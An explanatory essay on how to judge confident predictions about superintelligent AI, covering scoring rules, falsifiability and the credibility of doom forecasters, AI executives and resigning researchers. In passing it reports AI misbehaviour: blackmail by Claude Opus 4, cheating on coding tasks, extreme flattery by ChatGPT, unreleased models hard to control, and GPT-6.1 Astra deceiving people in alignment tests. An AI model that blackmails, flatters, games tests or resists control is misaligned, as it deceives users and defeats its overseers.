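# Can the Future of a Superintelligent AI Be Known? How to Weigh Confident Claims About the Course of History

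## What it means to claim knowledge of AI's future

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are about as old as the computer. They now range from human extinction to the end of most disease, with slower, less dramatic change in between. Many concern superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. No superintelligence has existed yet, so forecasters can't study past cases the way an insurer counts past house fires. Some are nonetheless nearly certain of their predictions. How confident they should be depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the older question of how much of the future anyone can know.

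As of December 2026, no known system is superintelligent. The strongest models work as agents that, given a goal and a computer, plan and carry out long jobs on their own, including programming work that would take a skilled person a full day or longer. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and the companies that build them are giving them more and more of their research. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. This matters for prediction because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

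### Four claims

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. They reason that such a machine would develop goals that conflict with human ones and would win the conflict. They call this the default outcome, but say people can still prevent it by not building the machine.

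The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in MIT News's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he predicted that molecule-sized robots would link human brains to the cloud in the 2030s and that human intelligence would have expanded "a millionfold" by 2045. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*, he calls that moment the singularity and expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

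Kapoor and colleagues also regard AI as transformative, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the large economic and social effects would take decades.

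The fourth claim circulates mainly on internet forums, among people who believe that a conscious being is already awakening inside existing chatbots. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) documents users who post long manifestos on behalf of such a being. Some of them speak of "the Spiral". A Reddit user quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul* (2026) described it as a fundamental constant woven into reality, meant to enlighten humans and other intelligent beings.

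This last claim is about an emergent AI entity, a supposed being that arises from existing AI systems without anyone designing it and has aims of its own. The word "emergence" appears in the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where one chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Yudkowsky and Soares also foresee goals that nobody chose, but in a machine that some company has yet to build. A superintelligence and an emergent AI entity are separate ideas. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the other, since a chatbot could in principle be conscious and still be worse than most people at planning.

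### Forecasts, prophecies and inevitability claims

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a claim about the future with a probability, a deadline and a test for whether it came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from experts in 1988 and 1997. As Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recount in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the experts had to state how likely each nation on a list was to declare, within 5, 10 and 25 years, that it had nuclear weapons. A declaration counted only if it was backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. Decades later, a stranger can check an answer such as "20% within 25 years" without asking the forecaster what it meant.

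A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and its deadline. A probability without a horizon is hard to interpret, because risk accumulates. If an event has the same chance f every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war with a 1% chance each year, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Two people who seem to disagree wildly about a danger may therefore only have different horizons in mind. People who do this calculation in their heads often get it wrong, either by adding the yearly figures to get 100% or by averaging them to get 1%.

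A prophecy is an unconditional claim about the course of history. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word in this sense and contrasted prophecies with scientific predictions, which are conditional ("if governments do this, that will follow"). The physicist David Deutsch instead calls any claim to know what is not yet knowable a prophecy, even if the claim is conditional. An inevitability claim is stronger than a prophecy in Popper's sense because it means that an outcome will happen whatever people choose to do. Someone can prophesy that English will displace most other languages and still think that determined governments could stop it, but not if they also call that outcome inevitable.

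By these definitions, none of the four claims is a forecast yet. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional, as the "if" in their title shows, so it is neither a prophecy in Popper's sense nor an inevitability claim. They say explicitly that they mean it literally, but they state it without a deadline or a probability. Kurzweil gives dates but no probabilities. A 2024 TIME article about him described the singularity as, in his view, the "inevitable destination". If that is a fair summary, his claim is stronger than a dated prediction.

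*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that its view of the future is uncertain. It describes what its two authors take to be the median outcome, the middle of the range of possible futures, and does not try to put probabilities on it. It also offers predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The Spiral comes closest to pure prophecy. It is described as a fundamental constant of reality, so the claim has no deadline, and it is hard to name an observation that would count against it.

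A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Tetlock and colleagues restricted their study to slow-changing matters, in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a country could start with a figure in that range, then raise it for a state with a weapons programme or lower it for Iceland. Superintelligence has no such base rate. A forecaster has to use other kinds of cases, perhaps earlier inventions or earlier predictions of doom, and different choices give very different starting estimates.

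Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so a single failure doesn't show that the forecaster was poorly calibrated.

### Scoring a forecast

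Forecasting researchers use formulas to score a forecast probability against the outcome. In the two most common, the Brier score and the log score, lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast therefore scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not, because the forecaster gave that outcome only a 10% chance.

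| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Under either formula, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, rather than raising it to sound bold or lowering it to sound careful.

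Brier scores also reflect how well forecasts distinguish cases where an event happens from cases where it doesn't, which calibration does not measure. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet, and their average Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better average score of 0.09, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

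The Brier score and the log score differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so someone who was certain and wrong does only a little worse than someone who was wrong at 90% confidence. The log score has no upper limit, so someone who gives an event zero probability and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. The log score seems the better guide for claims about humanity's fate, because the difference between "one in a hundred" and "impossible" matters a great deal there but barely changes the Brier score.

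### Why near-certainty needs special support

A forecaster who thinks an outcome is about 90% likely might consider saying 99% instead. Under the log score, this change lowers the penalty by 0.095 if the event happens (from 0.105 to 0.010) and raises it by 2.30 if it does not (from 2.303 to 4.605), so one miss cancels the gain from about 24 hits. If the true chance is p, the change improves the expected score only when p × 0.095 is larger than (1 − p) × 2.30, which requires p to exceed about 96%. Under the Brier score, the threshold is slightly lower, at 94.5%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 under the log score, again risks 2.30, and improves the expected score only if p exceeds 99.6%. Each such step towards certainty therefore offers a smaller gain for the same possible loss, and needs stronger evidence than the one before.

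People can sometimes be nearly certain of a result without knowing the details. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls", and one of their illustrations, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is a lottery ticket. Anyone can predict that the ticket will lose, even though nobody can say which numbers the buyer will pick or which will be drawn. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so the chance of missing the jackpot is above 99.99999%. Sceptics who say that nobody can ever predict anything should concede that such cases exist.

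A lottery player knows exactly how the draw works and can count every possible outcome. No such count supports the predictions about AI, which rest on arguments, whether they foresee human extinction by default, a merger with AI in 2045, or decades of slow change.

An argument can contain a mistake that its author has not noticed, which limits how much confidence it can justify. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes an outcome 99.9% likely. A reader is 90% sure the argument is sound and would give the outcome a 50% chance without it. The reader's overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95%. To reach 99%, the reader would have to be about 98% sure that the argument has no serious flaw. Few arguments about unprecedented events deserve that much trust, though several independent arguments for the same conclusion could together justify more confidence than any one of them.

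A record of past success can also support a confident claim, but it takes many predictions to build. A forecaster whose confident predictions come true 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. That chance doesn't drop below 5% until the run reaches 29, and even then the run shows only that the forecaster is probably right more than 90% of the time, which is much weaker than showing 99% accuracy. The past predictions must also resemble the one at issue, since 29 correct predictions about next year's chips are little evidence that a forecaster can predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built.

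The same applies to people who are sure that nothing terrible will happen. By the compounding formula, being 99% certain that AI will cause no catastrophe over the next hundred years means putting the risk at about one in 10,000 per year. That may be right, but it is a very precise estimate for a technology that changes every few months. Saying that AI will probably be fine, or that it could kill us, needs much less support than saying that either will happen.

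A warning does not have to be nearly certain to be worth acting on. People insure their houses against fires they think very unlikely, and a 10% chance of extinction would be an emergency by any ordinary standard. Someone could therefore reject the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares and still support much of what they ask for. A forecast of extinction also can't be scored like other forecasts, because nobody would be left to record that it had come true. It can only ever count against the people who made it, so observers who want to assess their judgement have to look at their predictions about smaller and earlier events.

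## Restating the claim so that it could turn out false

A claim about AI becomes a forecast once it specifies what will happen, by when, under what conditions, and how confident the person making it is. Public claims usually leave out at least one of these. Filling the gaps determines whether later events can count against the claim. Popper called a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. A claim that no observation could contradict gives people no reason to expect one future rather than another.

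### Kinds of prediction

The kind of evidence we can have for a claim depends on its form. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) use "prediction" for anything that narrows what people should expect of the future. They sort predictions about AI into timelines, scenarios, plans and a mixed group of general statements.

A timeline gives a date for a milestone. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass his test about 30% of the time. In the test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by its written answers. Anyone can check a timeline when the date arrives. Until then, the best evidence is how the forecaster did on nearer milestones and how other people did with similar predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found that people did badly at predicting human-level AI.

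A scenario is a conditional prediction. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can check this prediction until such an AI exists, though economists can study what narrower software has done to jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also a scenario, so if governments took their advice and nobody built a superintelligence, nobody would learn whether the claim was true.

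A plan is a prediction that a particular method will work. One example is the claim that engineers can create AI by copying a person's brain in detail and running the copy as software. Plans often break into steps that people can test early. A team could simulate a worm's brain first and then a mouse's, and each result would be evidence about whether the full plan would work. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the team may have run out of money.

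General statements include claims that something is impossible and claims about AIs of every type. Deutsch, for example, has argued that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. A single AI built without one would refute him, while failed projects would only make his view more plausible. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs in general will have certain potentially dangerous behaviours. Researchers can look for these in existing systems, but people often disagree about whether those systems resemble a superintelligence closely enough for the results to apply to it.

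Some claims seem to predict nothing until someone restates them. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof". Armstrong and Sotala derive a weaker prediction from his argument, that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI, which programmers could check. They also identify an assumption that Lucas left unstated, that a real program behaves more like a perfect logician, who can prove everything provable, than like a human being, who copes with contradictions. The restated claim should include such assumptions among its conditions.

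People can distort a claim when they restate it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recall Schopenhauer's advice to win arguments by stretching an opponent's claim as far as possible and shrinking one's own. They recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that could still turn out false, even if the claim's author would not accept it. That version often rules out less than the original seemed to. For instance, a machine could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though the researcher Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can do better than all others in every possible circumstance.

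### The clairvoyance test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard devised a check on wording that he called the clarity test (also known as the clairvoyance test) and presented it in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgement. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI transform medicine by 2035?" fails because the clairvoyant would know every diagnosis and drug trial of 2035 but would still have to ask what counts as transforming medicine.

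Old forecasts show why this matters. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed many of them in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that wanted to know how well people predict events ten or more years away. He could judge some of the forecasts decades later, but for others he could not tell what would have made them true.

| Made in | Forecast | What the clairvoyant would have to ask |
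|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Carbon dioxide in the air will reach 380 parts per million by 2000 | Nothing |
| 1980 | World population will grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 | Nothing |
| 1964 | Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 | How accurate is "reliable"? |
| 1964 | A central data store with wide access will be in use between 1971 and 1991 | Is "wide" thousands of people, or billions? |
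| 1964 | Automation will have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 | Would a machine that only plays chess count? |

The carbon dioxide forecast was wrong, since the level in 2000 was about 370 parts per million. But the size of the error was known, so the next forecaster could learn from it. The data-store forecast is hard to prove wrong, because the decade in which it came true depends on what the reader takes "wide access" to mean.

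A precisely worded forecast can still become ambiguous if the world changes. One forecast that Open Philanthropy lists as precise, made in 1987, was that 52.0% of women aged 15 to 64 in Germany would be registered as employed in 1990. East and West Germany united in October 1990, so the clairvoyant might ask which Germany the forecaster meant. A forecast can also be hard to check because records differ. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who later tried to check this found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. A careful forecaster therefore names the source or panel that will settle the forecast.

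Forecasters in the exercises Muehlhauser studied often gave no degree of confidence, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", so nobody can check their calibration. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described how American intelligence agencies have addressed this problem by attaching numbers to their verbal labels. He also warned against saying 100%. He called it a myth that one CIA analyst was 100% sure Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, and said that several analysts were 90% or 95% sure, because someone else could have been hiding there. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that an ambitious analyst might prefer to say 100%, because being right at 95% doesn't make a reputation the way being right at 100% does. A listener should therefore ask for odds before taking "certainly" literally.

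Putting a number on a vague claim does little to make it testable. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone with the same records could check, with "P(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. People quote their P(doom) without always meaning the same event or the same century. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) removed that ambiguity in *Conditional Trees* by asking for the chance that the human population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Nobody can look up the answer as Graunt's readers could, but two people who both answer "10%" are at least giving the same probability to the same event.

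### An example

Take the claim that a superintelligent AI is coming and will decide the course of history, whatever anyone does. It has no date and no probability, and it runs three assertions together. Separated and dated, they become:

- (a) AI that beats the best humans at almost all cognitive work exists by the end of 2035.
- (b) If so, AI systems rather than people hold deciding power over major events by 2045.
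- (c) No feasible choice made from now on would have prevented this.

The dates are additions to the original claim, and a believer may prefer later ones, which is fine as long as they pick some date. Without a date, the claim could never be shown to be false, because the AI could always arrive later.

Part (a) is a timeline. The clairvoyant would want to know what "almost all" means, whether one system has to do everything, and whether a system counts if a company keeps it secret. A panel could list 100 kinds of cognitive work in advance, from proving theorems to negotiating contracts. Judges would then compare the AI's work with that of leading human specialists without knowing which is which. Part (a) would come true if a single system, released or not, beats the specialists at 95 or more of the 100 in tests that the panel can inspect. The 95 is arbitrary, but a believer and a sceptic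 only need to agree on it beforehand.

Part (b) is a scenario, so it lapses if (a) fails. "Deciding power" is the difficult phrase. McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem when they defined "administrative disempowerment", and they solved it with thresholds. Their question resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of the following:

- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population, or 0.5% of national output, for over a year;
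- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer;
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or longer;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year or longer.

A badly designed fraud detector could meet the first threshold without deciding the course of history, so (b) needs a higher one. A reasonable threshold is that AI systems settle questions of war, taxation and law in countries that together produce most of the world's economic output, and officials who try to overrule them fail. By this rule, a parliament that lets an AI draft its budget still holds power if it can reject the draft. The rule doesn't settle how to count a government that never tries to overrule its AI, so the panel would have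 to decide that in advance.

Part (c) is a general statement, and it fails the clairvoyance test outright because Howard's clairvoyant knows everything that happens but not what would have happened if people had chosen differently. The word "feasible" also needs a clearer definition. If it means "likely to be chosen", (c) means only that people won't do what they are unlikely to do. A more useful definition covers any choice that governments or companies have the means to carry out, however unlikely they are to make it.

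Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that nobody can objectively settle such counterfactual claims, but argue that the claims need not be hopeless. They propose asking forecasters with good records to estimate the chance of an event if a given policy were adopted immediately, and again without it. The difference is the policy's estimated effect. To encourage care, the organisers split the forecasters into two separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. If both teams thought that some feasible policy would greatly reduce the chance of (b), that would be evidence against (c), though not proof, since Karger and colleagues concede that two teams can share a misconception.

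The original claim is true only if all three parts are, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who accepts (a) and (b) but rejects (c) believes that AI will take over if people carry on as they are, but that people could still act differently.

### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is technically falsifiable. It would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with present techniques and humanity were still thriving decades later. But this test would risk everyone's life, so critics want to know what the theory behind the claim implies about weaker AI.

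Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies almost nothing testable. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. They agree that demanding an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable, so they ask for a theory that has made successful predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory that predicts only the behaviour of future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally suggest that today's AIs plot against humanity, but the millions of people who use these AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, rarely if ever catch them plotting.

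Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence of an AI's goals, because companies train chatbots to imitate people and seem friendly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because people know a great deal about why colleagues bake, and nobody has repeatedly trained the colleague to appear generous.

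Both sides also cite the same AI misbehaviour as support. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model and extreme flattery by ChatGPT, and say this is what one would expect of AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human. Because both theories can explain the six cases after the fact, the cases do little to decide between them. For the cases to count, each side would have had to say beforehand how an alien failure would differ from a human one.

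Each side would also need to state how often it expects bad behaviour, because if bad behaviour is evidence for alien drives, good behaviour must be some evidence against them. Suppose the alien-drives theory implies a 2% chance of serious misbehaviour in a given test, and its rival implies 0.1%. One bad result multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 20. One clean result multiplies them by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.981, so it takes about 156 independent clean results to cancel the bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat a single case of blackmail as stronger evidence than a single polite conversation, but they can't dismiss millions of polite conversations as worthless without saying how often they expected trouble.

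Defenders of the doom argument have replied online with the example of a house fire. Someone who warns that a fire will kill the occupants also predicts that the room will get hotter first. Similarly, people worried about AI predicted that general, agent-like systems would come within a lifetime, when many others thought this impossible. Such predictions distinguish them from people who doubted that AI would get far, but not from people who expected equally capable AI and a good outcome, who have no distinctive early predictions either. Critics respond that someone who foresees an asteroid strike should be able to point to the asteroid in the sky, and that anyone whose deep theory of intelligence makes them 99% sure of doom should be able to use it to predict something else.

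The critics have the stronger argument about near-certainty. A theory that has made no successful predictions its rivals missed can still be true and still justify worry, but its record doesn't justify a probability of 99%. Near-certainty that AI will turn out well is also unjustified, because observations that fit both views can't make either nearly certain.

### Signs named in advance

A good early sign is reasonably likely to appear and would change people's minds if it did. In a made-up example from Karger and colleagues, the chance that the world economy will be growing by over 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI can solve more than 70% of a set of programming problems by 2030, and 10% if it can't. Learning who won the baseball World Series would not change either figure.

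McCaslin and colleagues looked for signs like this. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, most of them highly concerned, and three superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts have proved unusually accurate. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical of the danger, then estimated how much each answer would change their minds about extinction by 2100. The table shows some of the signs that one or both groups found informative.

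| Sign | Deadline | Who found it informative |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cross one of the thresholds for administrative disempowerment | 2030 | Both groups |
| Developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI because it sought power, for example by hacking or manipulating people | 2050 | Both groups |
| No AI exists that is both highly capable across many subjects and aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend | 2070 | Concerned experts |
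| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | Sceptical superforecasters |
| Pathogens that could cause human extinction become feasible | 2030 | Sceptical superforecasters |

The superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harms, and the experts to what AI can do and whether developers have aligned it. With so few participants, that difference may not appear in a larger group. None of the signs came close to settling the matter. For the superforecasters, their favourite, large-scale deaths, had on average only 6.34% of the value of the most informative possible question.

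Naming a sign commits people to change their minds if it fails to appear. The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 17% on average. Suppose an expert with that estimate gives a sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030 and would raise the estimate to 33% if it did. If 2030 passes without the sign, the expert has to lower the estimate to 13% to stay consistent, because 0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 13% = 17%.

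One online writer doubts that today's safety results will carry over to stronger AI, but says that one result would count against this view: a model built much like current ones that routinely does advanced research in nearly every field and remains as safe as today's chatbots. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist human control in some circumstances but not in others, while developers find and fix problems. A sudden jump from harmless to uncontrollable would refute this forecast. So would a run of new models that each proved harder to correct than the last, and people could see that happening before it was too late. Barnett and colleagues give no dates or thresholds for either outcome, so their optimistic forecast needs restating in testable form, as do the predictions of doom they criticise.

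## Weighing who makes the claim: company leaders, prophets and AI systems

Most people can't check a claim about superintelligence themselves and have to rely on someone's word, whether it comes from a chief executive, a former employee, a stranger on a forum or a chatbot. Such testimony is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of executives whose companies were close to superintelligence would say so, and that 60% of those whose companies were far from it would also claim to be close, to please investors. The announcement then multiplies the odds that a company is close by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If only 5% of the second group would make the claim, it would multiply the odds by 18.

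The ratio depends on what speakers could know and on what they gain from being believed. Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain, though that doesn't make them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book, and donors who share their fears fund their institute. Barnett and his co-founders own a company that a halt to AI development would hurt.

### What the companies know

AI companies know things that outsiders don't. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the news site Axios for Mills's article *Scoop* (2026). They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills adds that these models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Outsiders can confirm part of this account, because an Anthropic mathematician used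 an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

The sources are anonymous, and if colleagues have all heard about the same test, their accounts are closer to one piece of evidence than to two dozen. Their private knowledge settles some questions about what the models can do now, but they still disagree about what comes next. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

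The companies gain from seeming close to a breakthrough, and also from seeming able to handle it safely. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Statements like these are easy to make, so what a company does against its own interests is better evidence.

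### How executives and witnesses make AI sound unavoidable

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published on their personal websites in autumn 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about 1,000 words and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about 10,000. Barkett read both closely for how they build their case and found four moves in each:

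- The author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei objects to leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to foresee the end of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- AI appears as the next stage of history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of rival methods and investment decisions to "deep learning worked".
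- The author admits that there are risks, but the forecast stays the same.
- The author leaves out competitors, revenue and investors, so that his company looks like a necessary part of the future and not like a business.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles would normally try to sound different, so the likeness probably comes from the position they share. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain some of it. But one person's reading of two essays is limited evidence, and the study has no comparison group of essays by people with nothing to sell. It also doesn't measure whether the essays persuaded readers.

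Amodei is a difficult case for this reading. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, and says humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett treats such caution as part of the persuasion, so confident and cautious passages both end up supporting the thesis. Barkett does usefully propose checking whether an admission of doubt narrows the claims that follow. Barkett judges that Amodei's opening disclaimers do not narrow his claims, but a reader could reasonably think that the five factors do.

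US senators have heard similar language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages into themes, and one of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause in development would happen.

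Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's view of AI. The evidence that the industry influenced senators is weaker than the evidence that both groups talked this way. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image in the first hearing, two hearings before Dally did. Leach gives no count of how often each theme came up, and acknowledges that Altman, who also testified, never explicitly called AI inevitable. Two other witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so they evidently thought companies could slow down.

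If nobody can stop AI, a law that tries to is pointless, which suits the companies it would restrict. Leach also notices that industry representatives called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stall it. Both can be true if regulation would only move the work to another country, but then the claim is about competition between countries and can be examined as such. Neither study shows whether AI development is inevitable, but both give readers a reason not to count the industry's repetition of that idea as evidence for it.

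### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker loses money or standing by giving it. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training the base models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that many executives speak in measured terms to the press but express fear in private.

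Some people suspect that AI companies warn about their products to advertise how powerful they are. Coxon's departure is evidence against this in his case. Mills (2026) reported in an earlier *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value. He did keep his OpenAI shares, and he gained attention from his resignation post, which received more than 115 million views.

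Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues fear, because he heard them say it, but a weaker witness to the danger itself. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. Giving up shares shows that he believes this forecast, but not that it is right.

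Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Employees seldom gain by admitting this about their employer, although Anthropic benefits from a reputation for frankness about risk.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model releases, left the company a few weeks later. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next. He argued that its practice of releasing systems and then fixing the problems makes periodic failures inevitable, and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI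 Resignation* reports that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

Robinson's account of how OpenAI prepares a launch is first-hand. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Consistent with that, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared because the model had done badly on alignment tests and deceived people more, as Voice of Sikkim also reported. Cancelling a launch is expensive, so the cancellation is better evidence than a press statement. It suggests both that the company will sometimes hold a model back and that its newest models have real faults.

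Outsiders can't judge how worried AI company employees are by counting public warnings. People who resign over safety are likely to be among the most worried, and colleagues who think the risk is small have little reason to write about it. Others may share the concerns of those who resign but keep quiet because speaking out could lose them money. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, was ready to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign.

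### What happens when a prophecy fails

People have also made large sacrifices for prophecies that turned out to be false. In December 1954 the physician Charles Laughead lost his job at Michigan State University because he kept promoting the prophecy of Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. Martin believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and flying saucers would rescue her followers.

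The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group, pretending to be believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they argued that people who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, will keep it after events refute it and even recruit harder, because each convert reassures them. In their telling, the group mostly avoided publicity until the flood failed to arrive. Martin then said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world, and the members rushed to tell the newspapers. The book became the classic example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people try to relieve by changing one belief or adding another.

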